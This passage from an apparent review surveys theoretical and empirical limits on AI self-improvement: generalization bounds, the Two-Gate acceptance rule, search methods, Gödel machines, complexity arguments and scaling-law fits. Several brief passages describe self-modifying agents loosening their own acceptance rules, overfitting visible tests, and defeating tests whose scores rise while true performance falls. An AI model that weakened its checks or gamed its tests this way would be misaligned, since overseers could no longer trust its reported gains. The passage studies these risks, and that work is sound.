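David Wolpert, who proved the original theorem, doesn't claim that the world is like this either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he calls the equal weights a mathematical tool. But he adds that rejecting them isn't enough to justify any particular algorithm, since one still has to say which problems are more likely. He compares a scientist who picks the method that does best on held-out data with one who picks the method that does worst. The two do equally well on average over all conceivable problems. A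 self-improving agent that keeps whichever changes test well is therefore also relying on an assumption about which problems are likely.

A general preference for simple patterns apparently works in many domains. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues observe in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) that nearly all random labelings are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the labels can produce them, whereas real datasets compress well. They also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The tables had no spatial structure for the networks to exploit, yet the networks performed well enough for the researchers to prove nontrivial generalization guarantees.

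Wolpert would reply that this preference is an assumption about which problems are likely, as he does to an earlier attempt to refute the theorem with algorithmic information theory. He is right, but a lot of evidence supports the assumption. The theorem allows an agent to get better at the tasks that actually occur, though not at every conceivable task.

### Agents that keep enlarging their hypothesis class

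An agent that can change its hypothesis class once can do it again and again, and this creates a new problem. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, divide the changes an agent can make to itself into five "axes":

- algorithmic: the update rule, its settings and when it stops
- representational: the hypothesis class
- architectural: how the agent's parts connect, including its tools and memory
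- substrate: the kind of machine it runs on
- metacognitive: the rule for choosing which changes to consider and accept

An agent's rule for accepting changes determines which hypothesis classes it can reach. Wang and colleagues call the union of these classes the policy-reachable envelope, and it contains every predictor the agent could end up with. Their main theorem is that PAC learning remains possible for every distribution if and only if the envelope has a finite VC dimension.

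If the envelope's VC dimension is finite, the ordinary VC bound applies to the envelope as if it were a single hypothesis class. If the dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a much larger set of points that the envelope can label in every possible way, and the agent can only guess the labels of the points it hasn't seen. The dimension can be infinite even when every class is small. A class containing a single predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but infinitely many such classes can together label any set of points in any way.

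Their example is an agent that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by computing a polynomial and checking its sign. It chooses an optimizer from a short menu, and it raises the degree of the polynomial by one whenever this increases its utility (the score by which it judges changes). A new optimizer only changes how the agent searches through the same predictors. A higher degree adds predictors, and polynomials of degree $k$ have a VC dimension of $k+1$. With ten training examples, a polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels, even random ones, so the agent can't use its fit to those examples to judge how well it will do elsewhere. The guarantee still holds if the degree is capped. Wang and colleagues see the same danger in a coding agent that keeps editing its tools and procedures until it passes a visible set of tests.

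The mathematics is textbook VC theory applied to a new object, as they more or less acknowledge. Their proof that self-modification can destroy learnability also assumes an agent whose utility includes a bonus for capacity itself, and it is hard to see why anyone would build one. They reply that an agent without the bonus can still cross the boundary if nothing caps its capacity. That seems right, but an agent that crosses it loses only a guarantee that covers every distribution, and may still learn well from the one it faces.

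Once the hypothesis class has infinite VC dimension, no change to the update rule can restore the guarantee of learnability. A faster ordinary computer doesn't reduce the number of examples an agent needs, so in this framework compute can't replace data. Switching to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can even make learning impossible. For example, a threshold that could be any whole number is easy to learn in principle, but a machine with $N$ internal states can't tell more than $N$ such thresholds apart. Every physical agent has this limitation, although in practice the numbers it deals with are limited too.

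As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose the Two-Gate rule. The agent first fixes a large reference class with a capped VC dimension $K$, where the cap depends on how much training data it has. It also sets aside some examples for validation. It then accepts a change only if

1. the new hypothesis class stays inside the reference class, and
2. the error on the validation data falls by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$.

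Here $\varepsilon_V$ bounds, with high probability, the gap between measured and true error for every predictor in the reference class, and $\tau$ is a margin the designer picks. In the worst case, the old predictor's true error is $\varepsilon_V$ lower than measured and the new one's is $\varepsilon_V$ higher, but the true error still falls by at least $\tau$.

This limits how many changes the agent can ever accept. With a starting error of $R_0$ and a best possible error of $R^*$ in the reference class, the number is at most

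$$\frac{R_0 - R^*}{\tau}.$$

With a starting error of 0.30, a best error of 0.05 and a margin of 0.01, the agent can make at most 25 changes. A change that lowers the error by 0.10 uses up ten of them. Reducing the margin to 0.001 allows up to 250 changes, but their combined gain still can't exceed 0.25. To get its error below 0.05, the agent needs a larger reference class and more data to support it.

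The rule also has to stay in force. An agent that can edit its own acceptance rule has a reason to loosen it, since a looser rule accepts more changes that look good. Wang and colleagues suggest having outsiders enforce the rule, or requiring every edit to the rule to preserve the cap, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

### The data cost of confirming small gains

The validation data impose a limit of their own. With $n_v$ validation examples, the possible measurement error is about

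$$\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n_v}},$$

so halving it takes four times as many examples. An agent whose improvements are getting smaller therefore needs more and more data just to tell whether they are improvements. Confirming a gain half as large takes about four times the validation data.

The same thing happens when an agent merely compares two versions of itself on the same examples. Suppose they disagree on 10% of the examples. To detect a gain of $g$ in accuracy at two standard errors, the agent needs about $0.4/g^2$ examples, which is 1,000 for a gain of 0.02 and 4,000 for a gain of 0.01. If each gain is half the one before, the sixth is 0.000625 and takes about a million examples to confirm, although all six add up to less than 0.04.

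The fourfold rule assumes that the two versions disagree just as often when the gain is smaller, but a small change may affect only a few predictions. If the new version corrects some mistakes and makes no new ones, the agent needs only about $4/g$ examples, or 200 for a gain of 0.02 and 400 for a gain of 0.01. Changes that fix many mistakes but introduce almost as many need the most examples to confirm.

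Testing lots of candidates, on the other hand, is surprisingly cheap. A standard bound that Goldblum and colleagues use implies that an agent choosing among $k$ candidates with $n$ validation examples should allow for an error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.012 for a single candidate and 0.029 for a million. Goldblum and colleagues also found little overfitting in practice when they used cross-validation to choose among many models. The calculation assumes that the agent lists its candidates before looking at the validation data. If the agent uses earlier results to design the next candidate, it needs fresh examples or a bound like $\varepsilon_V$ that covers the whole reference class.

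### Why real learners often need less data

Worst-case bounds are very loose for neural networks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does far better than these bounds predict, which they attribute to helpful biases and benign data. Goldblum and colleagues show that a bound can take this into account if it depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the trained network, instead of on the number of parameters.

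For a network with a million 32-bit parameters trained on 50,000 examples, a bound that counts all 32 million bits allows a gap of about 15 between the error rates on training data and on new data. This is meaningless, because error rates can't differ by more than 1. If the trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, the allowed gap is about 0.26. That gap halves if the agent gets four times the data or finds an equally accurate network that compresses to a quarter of the length. So an agent can improve its guarantee by finding a simpler explanation of the examples it already has, which takes compute but no new data.

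PAC bounds are also pessimistic because they allow a new worst-case distribution for each target error rate. In the example with 100 rare points, the points became rarer as the target got stricter. But an agent in a fixed environment faces the same rare points throughout. If their total probability stays at 4%, guessing all of them gives an error rate of 2%, which falls by half with every 1,700 or so examples, to 1%, then 0.5%, and so on. Each example still removes less error than the one before. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) studies learning curves of this type, where the distribution stays fixed as the data grow. Researchers fit scaling laws to find out which kind of curve real systems follow.

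### Choosing which questions to ask

All the bounds so far apply to passive learners, which take whatever examples come. An active learner chooses inputs and requests their labels. Suppose it has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. It first queries 0.5, and the label shows which half contains the threshold. It then queries the middle of that half, and keeps halving the interval this way. After 10 queries, the interval has length $1/1024$, or about 0.001. A passive learner needs about 1,000 random examples to do the same, because some of them have to land close to the threshold. To narrow the interval to 0.000001, the active learner needs 10 more queries, while the passive learner needs about a million examples in total.

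This is a large advantage for an agent that can run its own experiments, provided that something outside the agent supplies the answers. But it doesn't extend to every problem. Suppose the label is yes only inside an interval 0.001 wide, somewhere between 0 and 1. Until the agent queries a point inside the interval, every answer is no and rules out only a tiny region, so the agent may need about 1,000 queries just to find the interval.

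*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) shows that, when there is no noise, a quantity called the "star number" separates these cases. It is the largest number of points for which the class contains some baseline hypothesis and, for each point, another hypothesis that differs from the baseline at that point and none of the others. The star number is 2 for thresholds but infinite for intervals, because a narrow enough interval can always pick out a single point. Choosing queries makes the worst-case data requirement grow more slowly as the error target shrinks if and only if the star number is finite. *Active Nearest-Neighbor Learning in Metric Spaces* (2016) proves a no-free-lunch result for active learning too, showing that any active learner that asks about fewer than half of the possible inputs fails on some distribution.

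Noise reduces the advantage an agent gets from choosing its own questions. If every answer has the same 20% chance of being wrong, the agent can repeat each question a few times and still find a threshold quickly. If the answers become nearly random close to the threshold, repetition helps much less. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) reports that exponential savings in data typically occur only with fairly simple hypothesis classes and favorable noise.

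Active learning always saves labels when no hypothesis is perfect, though the savings are smaller. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proved that for every hypothesis class, the main term in the number of labels is smaller for active learners by a factor proportional to the best hypothesis's error rate. If that error rate is 5%, the main term is about 20 times smaller, ignoring constants. For $d = 100$ and an excess error of 0.01, it drops from 50,000 labels to 2,500. Halving the excess error to 0.005 still quadruples the main term for both learners, to 200,000 labels for the passive one and 10,000 for the active one.

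## How much can faster computation and better algorithms add?

An agent with a fixed set of data usually runs into other limits long before it reaches the hardware's maximum speed, which Benthall treats as the limit on what faster computation can add. Each increase in computing time improves the agent's accuracy less than the one before, some of its work is hard to speed up, and finding better algorithms takes a lot of resources.

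### What a more exact answer costs

Working out what data imply often means adding up an enormous number of cases. A forecast that depends on 100 uncertain yes-or-no facts has $2^{100}$ of them, about $10^{30}$. An agent can instead draw cases at random and average the results. With $N$ samples and a spread of $\sigma$ between individual results, the typical error is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}},$$

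so ten times the accuracy costs a hundred times the compute. If the true chance of rain is 30%, an agent that runs 100 simulated mornings typically misses it by 4.6 percentage points, and one that runs 10,000 misses it by 0.46.

The returns look better when measured by excess loss. A small error $\delta$ in a probability $p$ adds about $\delta^2/(2p(1-p)\ln 2)$ bits, which comes to 0.0072 bits for 100 simulations and 0.000072 for 10,000. Because the loss depends on the square of the error, doubling the compute halves the loss. But after the first 100 simulations, more sampling can remove at most another 0.0072 bits, and it cannot correct mistakes in the model that the agent is simulating.

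A better algorithm can also change the exponent. If the agent averages a smooth function of one variable over $N$ evenly spaced points, the error falls as $1/N^2$, so ten times the accuracy takes only 3.2 times the compute. With $D$ variables, the error of an evenly spaced grid falls as $N^{-2/D}$. For 20 variables, ten times the accuracy takes $10^{10}$ times the compute with a grid, but only a hundred times with random sampling. Switching to the right method can therefore save a great deal of compute, but the agent can make each such switch only once.

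### Amdahl's law

Suppose an agent makes 90% of its own work faster, while the other 10%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times as fast. For $f = 0.9$:

| Speed-up of the 90% | Overall speed-up | Share of time now spent on the rest |
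|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% |

If an agent speeds up only the part of its work that takes 90% of the time, the overall speed-up can never reach 10. Once that part runs a hundred times as fast, doubling its speed again raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.6, whereas doubling the speed of the remaining 10% raises it to 16.9. An agent can therefore exceed this limit by speeding up the remaining part or by rearranging its work to need less of it, for instance by replacing some experiments with simulations.

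Even a tenfold speed-up may not improve predictions much. If excess loss follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.1, ten times the compute reduces that loss by 21%.

Repeating the same improvement method doesn't help for long either. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that optimizes other programs for speed and is then run on its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left for it to change.

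### Searching all programs for a faster one

An optimizer with a fixed set of tricks runs out of things to fix, but an agent could in principle search through every possible program. Leonid Levin published a method for this in 1973. It works on problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number:

1. Choose a total time budget $T$.
2. Run every program of length $l$ bits for up to $2^{-l}\,T$ steps, and check whatever it outputs.
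3. If no output is correct, double $T$ and start again.

The search gives short programs most of the computing time, but it eventually runs every program. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the bound for a version that runs all the programs in parallel. If some program of length $l$ solves the problem, the search takes at most $2^l$ times as long as running that program and checking its answer.

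The factor $2^l$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best program in the usual notation of complexity theory, which ignores constant factors. In practice, the factor can make the search too slow to use. On a computer that does a billion steps per second, Levin search takes at most about a second to find a 20-bit solution that runs in 1,000 steps. Finding a 60-bit solution with the same running time can take about 36,500 years, even though 60 bits is less than eight characters of text.

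Hutter's own algorithm replaces this multiplying factor with a one-time cost, and it also works on problems whose answers are hard to check. It spends 10% of its time listing all possible proofs, looking for ones that show that some program solves the problem within a stated time. Another 10% goes on calculating those time limits for the case at hand. The remaining 80% goes on running whichever program currently has the best limit. On an input $x$, the total time is at most

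$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\,\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $t_p(x)$ is the proven time limit of any correct program $p$, and the middle term is the time it takes to calculate that limit, multiplied by a constant. If a much faster way to multiply matrices exists and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm will match it to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices, although nobody has discovered it yet.

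The drawback is $c_p$, the number of steps needed to find the proof, which doubles with every bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, it exceeds $10^{300}$. Hutter admits that the constants are tremendous. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber regards both methods as academic exercises because constants beyond $2^{500}$ are meaningless in a universe of this size.

Schmidhuber's remedy is to reuse earlier solutions. His solver spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one and the other half on fresh programs. He first trained it on a simple pattern, a run of 1s followed by equally many 2s, which took about a third of a day on a personal computer. The solver then needed a few more days to find a program that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for up to 30 disks. What it had learned from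 the first task made this search about 1,000 times as fast. A thousand is about $2^{10}$, so the solver had roughly 10 fewer bits of program to find by trial and error.

### Rewriting only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes the Gödel machine, an agent that applies proof search to itself. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, code, goals and what is known about its environment. It rewrites itself only after proving that making the change now is better than continuing to search. That comparison includes any better rewrite it might find later, so the machine never makes a small improvement that would provably rule out a larger one. A rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

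Unlike Levin's and Hutter's methods, the Gödel machine takes constant factors in running time into account and can reduce them. But it has to find its first proof with its initial proof searcher, which uses a version of Levin search. A machine with a lifetime of $10^{18}$ steps will never make its first rewrite if the easiest proof takes $2^{60}$ (about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$) steps to find. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine can't benefit from changes whose value it can't prove within its limits of time and memory. He replies that some proofs are easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth a negligible effort, and that humans also struggle with hard proofs. That is fair, but it means that the easy proofs come first and the later ones may take more computation to find than they save.

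Search still takes a lot of computation in all of these designs, because the number of candidates doubles with each added bit of length. If nothing distinguishes the candidates in advance, an agent looking for the only one that works has to try about half of them on average. Only information about where to look can reduce that number, whether it comes from the designer, from data or from earlier tasks.

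### Accepting changes without proof

Practical systems use tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code and keeps versions that score well on benchmarks, raised its score from 20% to 50% on a set of software repair tasks, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). The agent used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead requires statistical evidence for each change, which means a trade-off between accepting bad changes, missing good ones and running more tests.

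No automatic test can, in general, avoid both accepting programs that fail and rejecting programs that succeed. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove this with a candidate program that contains a copy of the test. The candidate runs the test on itself, then fails at its task if accepted and succeeds if rejected, so the verdict is wrong either way. A test limited to a fixed number of steps and a finite list of candidates can select perfectly, but only according to the score within those limits. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which that score rises every time while true performance falls.

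The paper acknowledges that its proof uses classical tools, and most real candidate changes aren't built to contradict their own test. The result doesn't show how many good changes a practical test would miss. But the risk of a misleading score grows if an agent gets better at predicting its test's results.

Small mistakes in choosing changes can also build up. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, model an agent that earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step and values each step at $\gamma$ times the one before. It can hope for at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The agent's judgement is slightly off, so its initial choice may be worth up to $\varepsilon$ less than the best one. They prove that by step $t$, its expected future utility can fall short of what its original version would have achieved by as much as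 about

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The reason is discounting. At the start, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, and the agent may overlook any loss that counts for less than $\varepsilon$. It can therefore modify itself in a way that makes it perform well for a while and badly later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is all the reward the agent could still have earned. Making the agent's judgement ten times as accurate delays these losses by only 22 steps and, if the errors come from random sampling, requires a hundred times the compute.

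Errors of knowledge don't build up this way. An agent that optimizes perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01 loses at most 0.2 in total here, however often it modifies itself, because it never picks a successor that it judges to be worse.

The growing loss is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself without limit and that nobody corrects it, and they don't claim that a typical agent would perform this badly. Their model doesn't cover an agent that periodically compares itself with its older versions and goes back to one that did better. Still, the theorem shows that self-modification by a nearly rational agent isn't always nearly harmless.

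### Enough data, too little time

An agent can also have all the data it needs and still be unable to work out what they imply. In a parity problem with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, for example, the label is "yes" if an odd number of the inputs in a hidden subset are "yes". There are $2^{1000}$ possible subsets.

The problem is easy without noise. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, notes that $r$ independent labels are enough to tell apart a family of $2^r$ such functions. Each label gives one linear equation, so 1,000 independent examples determine the subset, and a computer can solve the equations in about a billion steps.

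Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each one then carries about 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so the agent needs at least about 1,900 examples. 3,000 examples are more than enough. The true subset disagrees with about 300 of the labels, while every other subset disagrees with about 1,500, and the chance that any of the others comes close to 300 is negligible.

But solving the equations no longer works, because it involves adding labels together, and the errors accumulate. The sum of 50 labels is right only 50.0007% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Here are three ways around this, with my rough counts replaced by orders of magnitude:

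| Method | Examples | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Test every subset | 3,000 | $10^{301}$ subsets |
| Solve random batches of 1,000 examples until one contains no errors | 3,000 | $10^{56}$ batches |
| Combine examples so that whole blocks of inputs cancel out | $10^{38}$ | At least $10^{38}$ steps |

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman devised the last method. It looks for pairs of examples that agree on, say, the first 125 inputs. Subtracting one example from the other cancels those inputs. After seven rounds, only 125 inputs are left, and each combined label is the sum of just 128 original ones. For $n$ inputs, the work grows roughly as 2 to the power of $n/\log n$, which is nearly exponential and still the best known rate. Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm is impossible, but some cryptographers design codes on the assumption that there isn't one.

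A wrong subset predicts no better than chance, even if it differs from the true subset by only one input. The agent's excess loss therefore stays at 0.53 bits until the agent finds the true subset, then drops to zero.

In the block method, extra data can also replace compute. With $10^{38}$ examples instead of 3,000, the agent can use a procedure that needs much less computation. This works only if such a procedure exists and saves more computation than it takes to read the additional examples.

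The right kind of data can help far more than a larger amount. If the agent can choose its inputs, it can set one input to "yes" and all the others to "no", and the label shows whether that input is in the subset. The agent can guard against wrong labels by asking 25 times and taking the majority answer. Doing this for all 1,000 inputs takes 25,000 questions and almost no computation, and if the errors are independent, the chance of even one mistake is less than 1 in 5,000. Lu's experiments on noiseless parity show a similar advantage. Learners that asked a well-chosen set of questions identified the rule in every trial. When informative examples were rare, learners that had to wait for them identified the rule within their label limit in only about 5% of trials.

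### Is complexity a ceiling?

Some researchers argue that hard problems like these rule out an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expects AI to surpass humans but doubts that its intelligence will then grow exponentially. One of his arguments is that even exponential improvement cannot overcome computational complexity. No amount of computing power can settle undecidable problems, for which no algorithm always gives a correct answer. Walsh concedes that complexity theory is largely about worst cases and that AI often relies on heuristics, shortcuts that usually work. But he thinks some problems will be too hard even for a superhuman intelligence that accepts approximate answers.

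On noisy parity with 1,000 inputs, a cleverer method reduces the work from $10^{301}$ subsets to $10^{56}$ batches without any new data or hardware. That is still out of reach, but with 100 inputs the same method takes minutes on an ordinary computer, whereas testing every subset at a billion per second would take longer than the age of the universe. Yampolskiy therefore overstated the case when he argued in 2015 that on some classes of problems, better solutions will come from more hardware and not from more intelligence.

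He also cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that a program improving itself in isolation gains very little information. The original program and the number $n$ are enough to specify the $n$th version, so a million rounds of improvement add only about 20 bits. The reasoning is sound, but the length of a program's description is a poor measure of its ability. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine perfect play, but nobody can compute it.

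In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen replies to the complexity argument, including a version by the technologist Ramez Naam. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A mind of intelligence 2 could then design only one of intelligence $\sqrt{2}$, or about 70% of its own. Branwen points out that this can't be right, because a program can always match its own intelligence by copying itself. Naam's assumption implies that each further gain takes more computation, and progress stops only if the supply of computation is fixed.

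Branwen's best point is that agents seldom need exact answers to the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard example of an intractable problem. Yet people have solved instances with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and they have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Approximation therefore avoids the limit set by intractability, but its returns still diminish because, as Branwen adds, gaining the last fraction of a percent can take enormous amounts of computation.

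Walsh's argument about constant factors and extra hardware depends more on the problem. If the work grows as the cube of the problem's size, a million times the compute allows problems 100 times as large. If the work doubles with each additional input, the same increase adds only 20 inputs. Faster code and more chips help a great deal with the first kind of problem and very little with the second, unless the agent can also find an approximation. Noisy parity shows that an approximation isn't always possible, which supports Walsh's claim about some problems, but it doesn't show that the predictions an agent needs for research, engineering or persuasion are among them.

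Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers Walsh and revisits his own earlier arguments. He notes that an AI doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, and that physical limits may be too far away to matter. Both replies are sound, since humans face the same limits. His suggestion that other kinds of computer would avoid the limits of complexity is much weaker. Quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems any more than ordinary computers can, and nobody has shown that they can solve the hardest search problems efficiently.

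Walsh also warns that shrinking gains may add up to a limited total, and Yampolskiy replies that the total may be unlimited. Both are possible, as with Chalmers's generations, but neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy offers measurements of a learning system that would show which is right. Branwen says that establishing a useful limit on AI would require a detailed analysis of how data and computation translate into performance on many tasks, and how that performance then affects the world.

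## What do measured curves of error against compute and data show?

Researchers have measured part of what Branwen asks for by training hundreds of language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, recording each model's loss on new text, and fitting a formula to the results. The fits all show diminishing returns, but their estimates differ on how much further loss can fall and how much compute and data that would take.

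### Model size and data

The best-known formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it in 2022 to more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. $E$ is the irreducible loss. The second term is the excess loss from too small a model, and the third is the excess loss from training it on too little text. People call this the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model the same team trained. The losses are in nats per token, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.

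Hoffmann's team published the values $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. With unlimited parameters, the term containing $A$ vanishes, but training on $10^{12}$ tokens still leaves the loss $410.7/(10^{12})^{0.28}$, or about 0.18 nats, above $E$. With ten times as many tokens, the excess is about 0.09 nats.

These values turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the colors of the dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Rounding did further damage. Writing $\beta$ as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected fit is

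$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}.$$

| Training tokens | Excess loss with unlimited parameters, 2022 fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{11}$ | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.18 | 0.085 |
| $10^{13}$ | 0.09 | 0.037 |

In the corrected fit, increasing the data from $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ tokens lowers the loss by 0.11 nats. Going from $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$ lowers it by less than half as much, so each token added in the second step reduces the loss, on average, by about 1/23 as much as each token added in the first.

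To get loss as a function of compute, we need to know how to divide a budget between model size and data. Training takes about $6ND$ operations. If $N$ grows as $C^a$, where $C$ is compute, then $D$ grows as $C^{1-a}$, and the two excess terms shrink as $C^{-\alpha a}$ and $C^{-\beta(1-a)}$. The slower term eventually dominates, so the best choice makes the two exponents equal, with $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Excess loss then falls as a power of compute with the exponent

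$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta},$$

which *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also derives. The corrected fit gives 0.178, so halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute. It also gives $a \approx 0.51$, which means that model and dataset should grow at nearly the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. That advice has held up better than the original coefficients, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it.

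### How far away is the floor?

Ord's estimate that halving the error takes a million times the compute came from a fit with no floor. Halving only the error above the floor takes far less. Leaving out the floor also distorts forecasts. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to small models and used them to predict the loss of larger ones. The curve without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for a 12-billion-parameter model.

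Including a floor requires estimating it, and the newest fits show how uncertain the estimates are. The Chinchilla law assumes that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it helps large models more, and proposed a formula that allows for this:

$$L(N,D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E.$$

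With $k = 1$ this is the Chinchilla law. They fitted both formulas to two sets of training runs, an existing one called Farseer and their own, SK-Grid, and got values of $k$ between 0.31 and 0.45. The last two columns follow from their coefficients:

| Runs and formula | Estimated floor | Data needed to halve the data-limited excess | Compute needed to halve the whole excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, Chinchilla law | 0.45 | 18 times | 230 times |
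| Farseer, new formula | 0.03 | 76 times | 15,000 times |
| SK-Grid, Chinchilla law | 1.75 | 9 times | 72 times |
| SK-Grid, new formula | 1.14 | 35 times | 740 times |

(Floors from different sets of runs aren't comparable, because loss depends on the text and on how it is measured.)

The new formula has a lower floor than the Chinchilla law, so halving the excess loss above that floor means a larger reduction in loss. The formula can therefore look much more pessimistic yet require less compute to reach the same loss. Reducing the loss of a model in SK-Grid from 2.5 to 1.9 would take roughly 20,000 times the compute under the Chinchilla law, because 1.9 is close to its floor, but only about 260 times under the new formula. The new formula also allows losses below 1.75, which the Chinchilla law rules out.

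On SK-Grid, the new formula predicted the loss of three much larger runs with an average error of 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla law. On Farseer, the two were about equally accurate on the largest runs. Videau and colleagues warn against taking the near-zero floor for Farseer literally. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is floor.

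### Why power laws?

One explanation is that a learner picks up common patterns first and rarer ones later. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate chunks, each of which it either has or lacks. For example, the $n$th most common chunk might be needed with a frequency proportional to $n^{-1.5}$, and each chunk might lower the loss by the same amount whenever it is needed.

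1. A model that has learned the $n$ most common chunks still makes mistakes on all the rarer ones.
2. The combined frequency of those rarer chunks is roughly proportional to $n^{-0.5}$, and so is the excess loss.
3. To halve the excess loss, the model therefore has to learn four times as many chunks.
4. The last of these is $4^{1.5} = 8$ times as rare as the last one it knew. If the model must see a chunk a fixed number of times to learn it, it needs eight times the data.

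This gives a data exponent of 1/3, not far from the 0.366 of the corrected Chinchilla fit. Later chunks are needed less often, so it takes more data for the model to encounter them and it gains less from learning them, even though they are no harder in themselves. The worst-case PAC learning proof with 100 rare points relies on the same effect.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They also sorted a language model's behavior into skills and found tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the predicted power law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this account with a rival "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another and each takes equally long. Under the domino model, loss falls as fast with training time as with model size, which is closer to published results, according to the paper. The two exponents in the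 corrected Chinchilla fit are almost equal, which is consistent with this.

Loss can also follow a power law when the data contain none. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small neural networks to predict a random walk on a graph of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. No point or link was much more common than the others, yet the excess loss fell as a power of the amount of data, $D$, with an exponent of about 0.75. Averaging may partly explain this. A program that counts how often each step follows another has an excess loss proportional to $1/D$, because its estimates get less noisy as the counts grow.

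This means a power law in the loss is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, but it doesn't refute the frequency explanation for language, where word frequencies do follow a power law. When Barkeshli and colleagues replaced real text with simpler and simpler artificial text, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. The exponents therefore depend partly on what the agent is learning, and a better learning method may not raise them much.

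### When fresh text runs out

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, report that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the data term in the loss takes 6.7 times as much text. A developer who had already trained on the whole web would have to wait 64 years for web text to grow that much.

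The obvious alternative is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2023. If a dataset has $U$ different tokens and the model makes $R$ extra passes over it, the dataset is worth

$$U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

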